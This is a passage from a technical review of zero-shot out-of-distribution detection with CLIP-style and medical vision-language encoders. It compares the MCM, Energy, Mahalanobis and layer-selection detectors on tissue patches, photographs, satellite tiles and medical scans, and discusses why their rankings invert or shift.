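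The photograph and tissue tests also differ in how closely the outliers resemble the ID classes. Plants are mostly far outliers for ImageNet's classes, while lymphocytes are near outliers for a list of tissues. MCM also does worse on near outliers when the ID images are ImageNet photographs, so some of its fall would have happened without a change of domain. But similarity between outliers and ID images should only lower a score towards 50%, and MCM fell well below that.

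MCM also inverted on the satellite tiles, but De la Jara and colleagues found that the absolute strength of the match still separated the tiles from photographs. Absolute strength is less useful on tissue. Wisell and Sekeh's templates include "a histopathology image of" and "an H&E stained tissue patch of", and both fit every patch in the test, including the outliers. A strong match may therefore show only that the image is stained tissue, not which kind.

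Energy and QPM both respond to absolute match, and neither beats guessing on NCT-CRC. This is weaker evidence than it looks because half of QPM's score comes from captions, and the supplement contradicts itself on whether MSP and Energy use the class names or a trained layer. If they used the trained layer, problems with the class names could not explain their results.

For MCM, the inversion means that the outliers match one of the five names more clearly than the named tissues do. The bird results suggest one way this could happen. The birds matched many similar names at once, so the best match led by only a small margin. "Colorectal tumour epithelium", "normal colorectal mucosa" and "cancer-associated stroma" are also similar, and a tumour patch might match all three about equally. This is a guess, because Wisell and Sekeh do not report which names the patches matched.

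### Unfamiliar names and only eight tissues

CLIP learned mostly from ordinary pictures and captions, and may have learned little about what "cancer-associated stroma" looks like. Wisell and Sekeh similarly suggest that detectors relying on class names can invert in domains the encoder represents poorly. Names that mean nothing to the encoder would seem to produce guessing, with an AUROC near 50%, rather than inversion.

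That holds only on average over many possible sets of tissues. Patches of the same tissue look alike, so even a meaningless phrase may consistently match mucus better than muscle. In the extreme case, every patch of a tissue would have the same score, and the AUROC would depend only on the order of the eight tissues. The three outlier tissues can take 56 sets of positions in that order. In 16 of them, or 29%, the AUROC is one third or lower.

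MCM would almost certainly still fall below chance on different patches of these eight tissues, but it might not if three different tissues were held out. The three datasets do not independently confirm the result, because they all name and hold out the same tissues.

A single held-out tissue could also account for most of the inversion. The three held-out tissues are about equally common in the test, so the overall AUROC is roughly the average of their separate AUROCs. For example, if mucus had an AUROC of zero and debris and lymphocytes averaged 46.8%, the overall AUROC would still be 31.2%. The paper does not report separate scores for the three tissues, which would show whether this happened.

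The paper also doesn't report how often CLIP assigns the five named tissues to the right class, which would test more directly whether the names are unfamiliar. An encoder trained on biomedical images and captions did better, but that training changed both the image and text vectors, so the improvement doesn't show that the names were the problem.

### The gap between text and image vectors

CLIP places images and text in one space, but their vectors occupy separate regions of it, which researchers call the modality gap. In *Mitigating the Modality Gap*, Wang, Riddell and colleagues (2025) argue that this gap is why some outliers match the class names closely, and propose adding reference vectors made from a few in-distribution images.

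Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a mathematical argument that class names make poor reference points. They consider the vectors that would best classify a set of labelled images. For class $k$, the best vector points in the direction of

$$\sum_{i\in k}(1-\pi_{ik})\,z_i-\sum_{i\notin k}\pi_{ik}\,z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the vector of image $i$ and $\pi_{ik}$ is the softmax share that class $k$ receives for that image. Images of the class pull the vector towards them, most strongly when the model is unsure of them. Images of other classes push it away, most strongly when the model mistakes them for class $k$. The result is built entirely from image vectors.

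A text vector $r_k$ may partly point outside the space $S$ that the image vectors span. Hu and colleagues prove that its distance from the best vector $w_k^*$ then satisfies

$$\lVert r_k-w_k^*\rVert^2\ \ge\ 2\left(1-\lVert \operatorname{Proj}_S(r_k)\rVert\right),$$

where $\operatorname{Proj}_S(r_k)$ is the part of the text vector that lies inside $S$. If that part has length 0.8, the squared distance is at least 0.4. Hu and colleagues conclude that better prompts alone cannot remove the gap.

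This theorem is a limited explanation for detection errors. A dataset with thousands of images will usually contain 512 linearly independent image vectors, which span the whole of ViT-B/16's space and make the lower bound zero. The part of a text vector outside $S$ is orthogonal to every image vector, so it adds nothing to the text vector's dot product with any of them. It can affect detection only indirectly, for example by leaving some class names with a shorter part inside $S$ than others. The bound also does not measure the error when a text vector points in the wrong direction within $S$.

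A gap that is the same for every class cannot explain MCM's inversion. If every text vector were a good reference vector plus the same offset $g$, the offset would add the same amount, $v\cdot g$, to an image's match with every name, which would leave MCM's score unchanged. It would change QPM's score, and Energy's too if Energy used the class names. To invert MCM, the gap would have to displace some tissue names differently from others. It would also have to do more damage on tissue than on photographs, since the gap exists for photographs too and MCM reaches 97.7% on iNaturalist. Neither Wisell and Sekeh nor Hu and colleagues measured the gap on tissue.

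There is some experimental evidence that image-based reference vectors help on photographs. Hu and colleagues built a version of their method that needs only the user's class names. It starts with the text vectors and adjusts them whenever a test image has a high enough MCM score, using that image and CLIP's own predictions. With ImageNet's classes and the four classic outlier collections, average AUROC rose from MCM's 90.8% to 92.1%, and FPR95 fell from 43.9% to 30.5%. On Places, however, AUROC fell from 90.3% to 88.6%. Because the method also learns from the test images, the average gain may not come entirely from a smaller gap.

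Hu and colleagues tested on ImageNet, altered versions of it and CIFAR, but not on medical images. This version of the method could make results worse on tissue, because it learns from the images that MCM scores as most familiar, and on NCT-CRC those are likely to be mostly outliers. The first updates might move the reference vectors towards debris, lymphocytes and mucus.

### What Mahalanobis adds

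Mahalanobis is the only one of the five older detectors that models where the named tissues lie among the image vectors. Given true labels for its ID images, it doesn't need the class names, so neither unfamiliar terms nor the modality gap can affect it. Its good result on NCT-CRC shows that the image encoder separates the held-out tissues from the named ones to a useful degree, so MCM's failure isn't due to a complete lack of information in the image vectors.

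Wisell and Sekeh's four detectors, which also measure distance from ID images, score between 75.1% and 78.8% on NCT-CRC. None beats Mahalanobis there or on CRC-VAL, so the captions bring no visible benefit on colorectal tissue. Wisell and Sekeh also argue that these detectors can't invert, because both parts of the score rise for stranger images. That is true only if "stranger" means farther from the ID images or less like the class names. If an outlier tissue lay closer to the centre of a named group than most of that group's own patches do, its distance score would be lower than theirs when it should be higher.

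Part of the advantage on NCT-CRC may come from the dataset. Wisell and Sekeh don't mention splitting the images by slide or patient, so patches from one slide may have been used both to fit Mahalanobis and to test it. *STARC-9* also reports JPEG compression artefacts in NCT-CRC and warns that flaws in existing tissue datasets lead models to learn spurious features. If the artefacts differ between tissues, they could help a detector based on image vectors. Mahalanobis scores 8.8 points lower on CRC-VAL, which comes from different patients, but the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of patient, scanner and stain.

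Comparing Mahalanobis with MCM does not show what causes the inversion, because the two detectors differ in two ways. Mahalanobis replaces the class names with average image vectors, and it replaces the softmax with a distance that accounts for the spread of the ID images. Wisell and Sekeh did not run an experiment that could separate these changes, which would keep MCM's formula but replace each tissue's name with its average image vector. If the inversion disappeared, the text vectors would be the likely cause. If it remained, the problem would be using sharpness to tell these tissues apart, and better names would probably not help.

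## Energy and Mahalanobis: the same names with opposite results on photographs

The tissue study and the seventeen-dataset audit both test Energy and Mahalanobis, but their results on photographs rank the two detectors in opposite order. Wisell and Sekeh use 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and the iNaturalist plants as outliers, and report an AUROC of 98.5% for Energy and 93.1% for Mahalanobis. De la Jara and colleagues use all 1,000 ImageNet classes and report 42.7% for Energy, which is below chance, and 62.1% for Mahalanobis.

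Both studies used CLIP ViT-B/16. The audit's longer class list and harder outliers lower most scores, but MCM falls only 15.8 points, from 97.7% to 81.9%. Energy falls 55.8 points, mainly because the two studies computed different quantities under the same name.

### What the temperature does to Energy

In Energy's formula, $\tau\log\sum_k e^{c_k/\tau}$, we can write each cosine $c_k$ as the average $\bar c$ plus a deviation. If the deviations are small compared with the temperature $\tau$, then

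$$S_{\text{Energy}}\approx \tau\log K+\bar c+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)}{2\tau}.$$

De la Jara and colleagues give this expansion for a temperature of 1, the value they used. The first term is the same for every image. If an image's cosines with the class names have a standard deviation of 0.03, the last term is only 0.00045. At this temperature, Energy therefore ranks images almost entirely by their average cosine.

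CLIP's own temperature is about 0.01 after training. The deviations are no longer small compared with it, so the approximation fails, but another relation holds at any temperature:

$$\max_k c_k\ \le\ S_{\text{Energy}}\ \le\ \max_k c_k+\tau\log K.$$

With 100 classes and a temperature of 0.01, Energy exceeds the best cosine similarity by at most 0.046, so it behaves much like MaxLogit. The gap is that large only when an image matches every class name equally.

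Suppose one image has cosine similarities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 with four class names, and another has 0.25 with all four. At a temperature of 1, Energy is 1.612 for the first image and 1.636 for the second, so the second, which has the higher average similarity, looks more familiar. At 0.01, the scores are 0.300 and 0.264, so the first looks more familiar. The order changes at a temperature of about 0.046. CLIP's temperature was 0.07 at the start of training and 0.01 at the end, so Energy would rank these two images differently at those two settings, even with the same encoder.

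The ranking depends only on the cosines divided by the temperature. CLIP's published code returns cosines multiplied by about 100, so using a temperature of 1 with them gives the same ranking as using 0.01 with the raw cosines. "Energy with a temperature of 1" can therefore mean a score computed from either the scaled or the raw cosines.

MaxLogit approximates Energy at a low temperature, so comparing the two in the audit gives a rough estimate of how much the temperature matters. On the same ImageNet-1K images, with the same names and outliers, MaxLogit has an AUROC of 77.3%, 34.6 points above Energy. The temperature could therefore account for more than half of the 55.8-point gap between the studies. The class list and the outliers probably explain most of the rest.

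### One vector for the whole class list

The average cosine has a simple geometric meaning. If $t_k$ is the text vector of class $k$, and all vectors have length one, then

$$\bar c=\frac1K\sum_k v\cdot t_k=v\cdot\left(\frac1K\sum_k t_k\right).$$

At a temperature of 1, Energy in effect compares the image with one vector, the average of all the class-name embeddings. For a list of pet breeds, that average probably points towards pets. ImageNet's list includes dogs, tools and buildings, so its average has no obvious subject.

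The audit's results fit this explanation. The table shows AUROC in per cent from the run with all images. The ImageNet figures from that run differ slightly from those above.

| ID classes | MaxLogit | Energy, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 99.9 | 95.0 |
| Bird species | 98.7 | 93.7 |
| Dishes of food | 98.1 | 86.0 |
| Pascal VOC | 84.3 | 54.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | 89.5 | 50.0 |
| Caltech-101 | 88.3 | 49.1 |
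| ImageNet-1K | 76.9 | 41.2 |

Energy works fairly well on the three class lists with a common subject, but performs near or below chance on the four mixed lists. Shortening ImageNet's list from 1,000 classes to 200 raises Energy's performance only to chance.

Energy also does poorly on far outliers, which should be easier to detect than near ones. Averaged over the audit's datasets, it accepts 67.4% of far outliers and 58.7% of near ones. The other four class-name scores all accept fewer far outliers than near ones.

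De la Jara and colleagues group Energy with MaxLogit as a measure of level, but the best match and the average match can rank the same images quite differently, as they do on the satellite tiles.

### Class names or a trained layer

It is unclear from Wisell and Sekeh's supplement whether Energy and MSP use the class names or a trained layer. If they use the names, both scores are zero-shot, and a user needs nothing else. If they use the layer, which Wisell and Sekeh trained for up to 50 epochs on image vectors from the named classes, the user must collect and label images of every class before running the detector. Energy would then not be zero-shot, and its lead over MCM on photographs might come from the labels.

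A trained layer's outputs can differ by several units, whereas cosines differ by a few hundredths. A temperature of 1 can therefore let the best class dominate the trained layer's Energy, much as a temperature of 0.01 does for cosines. The audit's version of Energy keeps the usual temperature for trained classifiers but applies it to much smaller numbers.

The published results favour the description in which MSP is computed from class names. MSP would then differ from MCM only in temperature, and on tissue the two are never more than 2.8 points apart in eleven comparisons across four general-purpose encoders. A layer trained on labelled tissue would be unlikely to produce errors so similar to those from class names, especially since the trained layer in the COOkeD study detected held-out satellite classes much better than class names did.

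The evidence on Energy is mixed. In Wisell and Sekeh's comparison, it beats MCM on three of the four photographic outlier collections and ties on the other. But in Ming and colleagues' earlier comparison, MaxLogit did worse than MCM on ImageNet's classes, and MaxLogit should resemble Energy at CLIP's temperature. Wisell and Sekeh may have computed Energy from the trained layer, but the difference might also come from their prompts, since they averaged five templates for each class.

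### Mahalanobis with one image per class

Mahalanobis has no temperature, but it depends on the ID images used to fit it. In their main test, De la Jara and colleagues fitted it to 1,000 unlabelled images from each dataset, using CLIP's predictions as labels. For ImageNet-1K, that averages one image per class.

If the images are drawn at random and the guesses spread evenly over the classes, about 632 classes receive at least one image and 368 receive none. A class with no images has no mean, so its test images can only be compared with the means of other classes and may look unfamiliar even though the user named their class.

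Small classes also weaken the covariance estimate. When a class has only one image, its mean is that image, so the class adds nothing to the estimated spread. With 1,000 images in 632 classes, at most 368 deviations from the class means are independent, which is fewer than the vectors' 512 dimensions. The covariance matrix would therefore have no inverse without some correction, and the choice of correction would affect the score.

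Wrong labels are a less likely cause of the poor result. CLIP's test accuracy is about the same on ImageNet-1K (67.1%) and CIFAR-100 (66.7%), but Mahalanobis reaches 90.9% on CIFAR-100, where it has ten images per class. On the handwritten digits, Mahalanobis reaches 99.9% even though CLIP's accuracy is only 38.4%. However, these datasets have different outliers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of images per class.

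Wisell and Sekeh used true labels where available and only 100 classes. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) report an intermediate case. They fitted ordinary Mahalanobis to ImageNet-1K's labelled training set and tested it with the same encoder and outlier collections as the audit. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The averages in the second and fourth rows are calculated from the published results, weighting each collection equally.

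| Study | ID classes | Images for fitting | Outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De la Jara and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 with guessed labels | Two near and three far collections | 62.1 |
| Bolluyt and Comaniciu | 1,000 | Labelled training set | Two near and three far collections | 72.0 |
| Bolluyt and Comaniciu | 1,000 | Labelled training set | Three far collections | 77.4 |
| Wisell and Sekeh | 100 | Labelled images | Four classic collections | 95.4 |

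The larger, labelled set is associated with a gain of about 10 points, and leaving out the near outliers adds another 5. The remaining 18 points are associated with the shorter class list and the classic outliers. Differences in implementation may contribute to each step, but the better fit seems to explain less than a third of the gap between the audit and the tissue study's photographic tests.

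### Leaving out the directions that barely vary

Bolluyt and Comaniciu propose a change to Mahalanobis for pretrained encoders. The usual distance can be written as a sum over directions,

$$\min_k\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\bigl(u_j^{\top}(v-\mu_k)\bigr)^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $\mu_k$ is a class mean and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the ID images around their class means along direction $u_j$. Ordinary Mahalanobis uses every direction. ReMaD, short for reduced-rank Mahalanobis distance, keeps only the $m$ directions with the most variance.

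Dividing by a very small variance magnifies noise. If the small variance along one direction is estimated at a quarter of its true value, that direction contributes four times as much to the distance as it should.

ReMaD chooses $m$ without using any outliers. It normally keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the variance. It stops at 95% if the variance falls off slowly, meaning that the weakest direction needed to cover 95% still has more than 1% of the largest direction's variance.

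Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested three vision-language encoders on four ID datasets and averaged the results separately for near and far outliers. ReMaD had a higher AUROC than ordinary Mahalanobis in 22 of the 24 averages, tied with it at 100% in one, and was 0.3 points lower in the other. With OpenAI's CLIP and ImageNet-1K, ReMaD raised AUROC from 77.4% to 82.5% on far outliers but only from 64.0% to 65.8% on near ones. ReMaD needs labelled training images, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropping directions would help with the audit's 1,000 guessed labels.

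Their simplest baseline, Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, scored 50.0% on the far outliers, which is no better than guessing. It used the same image vectors and class means as Mahalanobis but left out the covariance, which shows how much the covariance matters. Replacing class names with average images is therefore not enough on its own to make a good detector.

Low-variance directions can help identify outliers. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a classifier trained on one kind of image concentrates its vectors in the few directions that separate its classes, so evidence that an image comes from elsewhere remains mainly in the low-variance directions. In ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classifiers, outliers' vectors had a larger share of their length outside the main directions than ID images' vectors did in 38 of 40 dataset splits. Removing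 low-variance directions could therefore discard useful information from such a classifier, even though it usually helped with frozen encoders.

### Recognising another domain but not a missing class

Yang and colleagues also ran Mahalanobis on a frozen DINOv2 encoder. DINOv2 was trained on images without captions and has no text encoder, so it is not a vision-language model and cannot compute MCM or any other score that uses class names. The experiment therefore tests distances between image vectors, and the results may not carry over to CLIP.

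The researchers used eight datasets and held out about a third of the classes in each. They tested the detector against images of the held-out classes and, separately, against images from other domains, including digits, scenes and chest X-rays. Average AUROC was 99.6% for other domains but 62.3% for held-out classes. On EuroSAT, it was 99.9% for other domains and 76.1% for held-out classes. These results support the earlier warning about the audit's perfect Mahalanobis score on satellite tiles.

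The contrast was greatest on colon tissue. Mahalanobis reached 99.9% against other domains but only 28.6% against held-out tissues, where its ranking was inverted. The images are small versions of the NCT-CRC patches, on which Wisell and Sekeh report 79.6% for Mahalanobis with CLIP. The two tests differ in encoder, image size and choice of held-out tissues, but the inversion shows that distance-based detectors can also have the problem that affected MCM.

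Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of information about the classes in DINOv2's vectors. As with MCM on tissue, however, a lack of information would on average produce chance-level results, not inverted ones. In one passage, they attribute the colon result to vectors from which they had removed the differences between known classes, but they describe the test as using the frozen vectors themselves. If they used the reduced vectors, removing those differences caused part of the failure.

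After the researchers fine-tuned DINOv2 on labelled colon tissue, Mahalanobis reached 91.1% on the held-out tissues, more than 60 points higher than before fine-tuning. A table entry that gives only "DINOv2" and "Mahalanobis" could therefore refer to either result.

### What a ranking has to specify

Anyone who publishes a ranking that includes Energy has to state the temperature, the scale of the numbers, and whether the score uses class names or a trained layer. For Mahalanobis, they have to state the number of ID images per class, where the labels came from, and how they treated the covariance. For both, they have to specify the exact encoder weights, the class list, the outliers, and whether the outliers come from the same domain as the ID images.

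Yang and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of ID images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of outliers, reversing the usual roles of ID images and outliers. On colon tissue, their FPR95 is 0.35% when the outliers come from other domains and 100% when they are held-out tissues, so catching 95% of the held-out tissues would require rejecting every ID image.

The two definitions can give very different numbers for the same detector. In the first section's example, 90% of ID images score above every outlier and the rest score below every outlier. The usual FPR95 is 100%, but the reversed figure is 10%, because catching 95% of outliers rejects only the lowest 10% of ID images.

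Papers need to list even the exact class names they use. Bolluyt and Comaniciu report that CLIP classifies 59.9% of ImageNet-1K images correctly, compared with 67.1% in the audit, although both evaluations used ViT-B/16 and the template "a photo of a". Differences in how the class names were worded are a likely cause, and they would change every score that depends on those names.

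## Newer and medical encoders: whether a better model settles the ranking

Most of the failures described so far involve one encoder, CLIP ViT-B/16. Researchers have since released stronger general encoders, as well as encoders trained on medical images and their captions. If a better encoder made all detectors reliable, their ranking would hardly matter.

### Three general encoders on the same tests

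De la Jara and colleagues repeated part of their audit with two encoders from 2025, Google's SigLIP2 and Meta's PE-Core. They compared MSP, MaxLogit, Energy, MCM and GL-MCM on thirteen test units, averaging DomainNet's six styles into one unit. The detector with the lowest FPR95 changed with the encoder on seven of the thirteen units. On ImageNet-1K, for example, it was GL-MCM for CLIP and PE-Core but MCM for SigLIP2.

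Most of these changes have little effect on FPR95. If a user changes the encoder but keeps the best CLIP detector for each dataset, FPR95 is on average 3.1 points higher with SigLIP2 and 1.8 points higher with PE-Core than it would be with the best detector for the new encoder, as calculated from the published tables. Applying the ImageNet-1K winner to all thirteen units raises FPR95 much more, by about 12 points with CLIP, 22 with SigLIP2 and 15 with PE-Core. Among these three encoders, then, the kind of image matters more to the choice of detector than the encoder does. There are exceptions, such as the mixed objects of Caltech-101. MSP was the best detector there with CLIP, but with PE-Core it accepts 32.5% of the outliers, while MaxLogit accepts 12.4%.

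MaxLogit comes closest to a safe default. It has the lowest average FPR95 with all three encoders (41.3% with CLIP, 31.1% with SigLIP2 and 27.1% with PE-Core), and with each of them it is the best of the five detectors on birds, pets, food, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. But MCM beats it on ImageNet-1K with all three, so someone choosing a detector by its ImageNet results would still not pick MaxLogit. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

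| ID images | Detector | CLIP | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | MCM | 60.7 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | MaxLogit | 75.7 | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| MNIST digits | MCM | 31.5 | 88.9 | 37.5 |
| MNIST digits | MaxLogit | 23.4 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| EuroSAT tiles | MCM | 99.6 | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| EuroSAT tiles | MaxLogit | 57.2 | 49.1 | 37.2 |
| EuroSAT tiles | Energy | 16.8 | 9.3 | 4.2 |

MaxLogit beats MCM on the digits with every encoder tested, but the size of the gap depends on the encoder. MCM accepts 8 percentage points more of the outliers than MaxLogit with CLIP and 79 points more with SigLIP2. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 more than halves the share of outliers that MaxLogit accepts and almost triples the share that MCM accepts, so whether SigLIP2 is the better encoder for digits depends on the detector. MCM's AUROC with SigLIP2 is still 82.4%, so the increase in its errors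 comes mainly from the least familiar digits.

In this comparison, SigLIP2 received images 512 pixels wide, while the other two encoders received images 224 pixels wide. This difference may affect the results for digits, which are only 28 pixels wide. However, MCM's poor results with SigLIP2 are not limited to one set of weights. De la Jara and colleagues also tested nine sets, three from each family, on five datasets. MCM's average FPR95 was 45.8% for the CLIP models, 59.6% for SigLIP2 and 38.8% for PE-Core, while MaxLogit's was 38.8%, 32.3% and 29.9%, respectively.

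MCM still ranks satellite tiles and photographs in the wrong order with both newer encoders. Its AUROC is 20.2% with CLIP, 13.4% with SigLIP2 and 27.8% with PE-Core. The newer encoders do separate the two kinds of image more cleanly, as Energy's AUROC rises from 95.9% with CLIP to 97.9% with SigLIP2 and 99.0% with PE-Core.

### Tissue with larger and newer encoders

Wisell and Sekeh tested their detectors on tissue with four more encoders: the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and captions. They report the same pattern on all five encoders. The table gives AUROC in per cent for the general-purpose encoders on the colorectal patches of NCT-CRC and the stomach patches of GCHTID.

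| Encoder | Colorectal: MCM | Colorectal: Energy | Colorectal: Mahalanobis | Stomach: MCM | Stomach: Energy | Stomach: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 31.2 | 43.6 | 79.6 | 39.9 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 52.1 | 60.4 | 86.3 | 51.4 | 61.4 | 53.3 |
| SigLIP | 63.3 | 60.9 | 84.8 | 56.0 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| SigLIP2 | 59.0 | 69.5 | 81.2 | 43.0 | 59.2 | 50.4 |

On NCT-CRC the order persists, with Mahalanobis at least 21 points ahead of MCM for every encoder in the table. The inversion disappears with ViT-L/14, where the worst of the nine detectors in the separate test split scores 49.6% on NCT-CRC, 50.5% on CRC-VAL and 49.6% on the stomach tissue, all consistent with guessing. With this larger model, MCM goes from rating outliers as more in-distribution than the real in-distribution images to barely separating the two. This contradicts the supplement's statement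 that these detectors invert on every general-purpose encoder.

Newer models do not improve steadily either. MCM has a lower AUROC with SigLIP2 than with SigLIP on both tissues, and on the stomach patches it again falls clearly below chance.

The ranking on the stomach patches also changes with the encoder. SMAP, which measures distance from ID images, led with ViT-B/16, but Energy leads with ViT-L/14 and SigLIP2, and MCM leads with SigLIP. These results are weak evidence for either Energy or MCM, because most of the scores are low and Energy may have used a layer trained on labels. Still, they mean that the advantage of distance-based detectors on tissue comes from the colorectal datasets, which share the same classes.

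SMAP overtakes Mahalanobis on NCT-CRC with SigLIP (87.6% against 84.8%) and SigLIP2 (85.7% against 81.2%). RCAP adds the same caption term as SMAP but stays below Mahalanobis with both encoders, so the machine-written captions probably don't explain SMAP's lead. Unlike RCAP, SMAP fits a separate covariance matrix to each group of similar classes.

### What medical training changes

With BiomedCLIP, the best single detector reaches 93.6% on the NCT-CRC test split, compared with about 80% with ViT-B/16. Wisell and Sekeh conclude that a specialised encoder improves every detector without changing their ranking, but their stomach results contradict the claim about ranking. With BiomedCLIP, Energy scores 75.6% there, MCM 71.9% and QPM 71.4%, while no distance-based detector exceeds 62.3%.

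The ViT-B/16 tests left open whether unfamiliar class names cause MCM's failure, and the same results help answer this. Moving from ViT-B/16 to BiomedCLIP raises MCM by 32 points on the stomach patches but raises Mahalanobis, which uses only image vectors, by less than 6. We would expect this pattern if the main gain came from matching images to tissue names, although the evidence is still indirect.

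Medical training can also make an encoder worse at rejecting non-medical images. Ju, Zhou and colleagues compared general CLIP with several medical encoders in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (MICCAI 2025). In each of three fields, they named two classes, such as a normal retina and diabetic retinopathy, and tested three kinds of outlier: images of other diseases, images with the same diagnosis but a different imaging method or organ, and 300 ImageNet photographs. For the detailed comparison, they used the encoder that best recognised the named classes in each field. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

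| Encoder and images | Detector | Other disease | Changed imaging or organ | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR, retina | MaxLogit | 40.3 | 42.8 | 73.8 |
| FLAIR, retina | MCM | 53.9 | 42.4 | 76.4 |
| UniMedCLIP, chest X-ray | MaxLogit | 44.0 | 62.5 | 47.2 |
| UniMedCLIP, chest X-ray | MCM | 53.7 | 75.9 | 62.9 |
| QuiltNet, lung tissue | MaxLogit | 60.9 | 38.1 | 83.2 |
| QuiltNet, lung tissue | MCM | 55.9 | 39.8 | 51.9 |

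FLAIR separates its two named classes with an AUROC of 94.3%, yet MCM on the same encoder barely beats guessing on other eye diseases. With about 300 images in each group, an AUROC of 53.9% could result from guessing, but 40.3% is too low to be chance. The ranking also changes with the encoder. MCM beats MaxLogit on all three kinds of outlier with UniMedCLIP but loses on two of them with QuiltNet.

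General CLIP has the opposite profile. Ju and colleagues report that it fails to classify the medical images but separates them from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 99%. They observe that some medical encoders put nearly all photographs into one of the named classes, which makes the detector overconfident. MCM is particularly exposed to this when there are only two class names, because its score then depends on nothing but the difference between two cosines:

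$$S_{\text{MCM}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-|c_1-c_2|/T}}.$$

A photograph that lies much closer to "pneumonia" than to "normal" counts as familiar, however poorly it matches both.

Ju and colleagues also had a language model write richer descriptions of each class, with typical signs, the organ and the imaging method. The best versions raised MCM's AUROC on other diseases to 66.7% for FLAIR, 71.1% for UniMedCLIP and 63.0% for QuiltNet. But the version that reached 71.1% with UniMedCLIP lowered the AUROC on photographs from 62.9% to 35.1%, and a shorter version lowered it to 13.3%. A hospital that chose its prompts by their results on other diseases could therefore get a detector that tends to give everyday photographs higher in-distribution scores than X-rays.

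### Using earlier layers of the encoder

An encoder such as ViT-B/16 processes an image in twelve layers, and the usual detectors use only the last layer's output. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether earlier layers provide better evidence for detection in medical images. It refines a method that De la Jara and colleagues published in 2025 for photographs.

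The method first passes each layer's output through the projection that normally follows the last layer, so that it can be compared with the text vectors. It then computes an MCM score for each layer and averages the scores over a subset of layers. The subset always includes the last layer and has at most four members, which leaves 232 candidates. For each candidate, the method sorts the averaged scores of the ID images into a histogram and computes the histogram's entropy. With 100 scores and four bins, the entropy is 1.39 if the scores are spread evenly and 0.17 if 97 fall in one bin and one in each of the others. The method keeps the subset with the lowest entropy, which is the one that scores the ID images most alike.

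Rai and colleagues found that, on brain scans with few ID images, AUROC varied by up to 19.3 points depending on the number of histogram bins. Their refinement averages the entropy over histograms with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins.

They tested it on two medical encoders. The first dataset, MIDOG, has ID images of dividing and non-dividing cells. Its near outliers come from other cancers, species and laboratories, and its far outliers are cell samples prepared differently. The second, OASIS, has MRI brain scans as ID images, CT scans as near outliers, and scans from two other collections as far outliers. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

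| Outliers | UniMedCLIP: MCM | UniMedCLIP: selected layers | BiomedCLIP: MCM | BiomedCLIP: selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG, near | 50.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 36.4 |
| MIDOG, far | 84.3 | 97.4 | 46.3 | 99.5 |
| OASIS, near | 55.2 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 97.3 |
| OASIS, far | 8.6 | 99.2 | 49.0 | 100.0 |

MCM ranges from 8.6% to 90.4% on the same brain scans, and it falls furthest below chance on far outliers, which should be easy to detect. Layer selection corrects most of this. But on MIDOG's near outliers, layer selection gains 4 points with UniMedCLIP and loses 16 with BiomedCLIP, falling well below chance with the latter.

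The selection rule cannot prevent such a failure because it doesn't use outliers. A layer that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy but detect nothing. If outliers consistently score higher than ID images, making the ID scores more alike separates the two groups more cleanly but leaves them in the wrong order.

MCM may also be a poor starting point for these datasets. *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) uses ten synonymous descriptions of one class as its MIDOG prompts. When the prompts are synonyms, how sharply the best match stands out is a poor indicator of whether the image belongs to the class. Some of the encoder's apparent weakness could therefore come from applying MCM to a list it was not designed for.

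### A new disease or a new scanner

Islam and colleagues found only a weak relation between entropy and detection across subsets of layers on MIDOG, so CLASP drops the entropy rule. Starting from the last layer, it ranks layers by how much information they add to those already chosen. For each selected layer, it keeps the similarity to every prompt instead of only the highest. On MIDOG with UniMedCLIP it keeps three layers, so ten prompts give 30 similarities. CLASP adds a 32-number summary of the image vectors, fits one Gaussian distribution to the ID images, and scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from it.

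On MIDOG's near outliers, CLASP reaches 87.5% AUROC with UniMedCLIP, against 47.3% for MCM. The similarities alone do slightly better, at 88.0%. The text prompts therefore carry useful information, and MCM loses it by reducing the similarities to a single maximum. The comparison with layer selection is less secure. The MIDOG figures for that method match those of Rai and colleagues exactly, but the MCM figures differ by up to 13 points between the two papers, so the test conditions probably differed.

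MIDOG's near outliers differ from its ID images in tumour, species and equipment all at once, so results on it cannot show which kind of change a detector responds to. The chest X-ray test by Islam and colleagues separates these changes. Its ID images come from one collection and show normal lungs or pneumonia. One set of outliers differs in class because the images show other findings, and another differs in patients because the X-rays are of children. The table gives AUROC in per cent for two prompts.

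| Encoder | Detector | Other findings | Children's X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP | MCM | 54.2 | 46.8 |
| UniMedCLIP | Selected layers | 64.3 | 20.2 |
| UniMedCLIP | Mahalanobis | 62.0 | 100.0 |
| UniMedCLIP | CLASP | 66.4 | 99.9 |
| BiomedCLIP | MCM | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| BiomedCLIP | Selected layers | 51.5 | 16.2 |
| BiomedCLIP | Mahalanobis | 53.2 | 95.7 |
| BiomedCLIP | CLASP | 57.3 | 96.0 |

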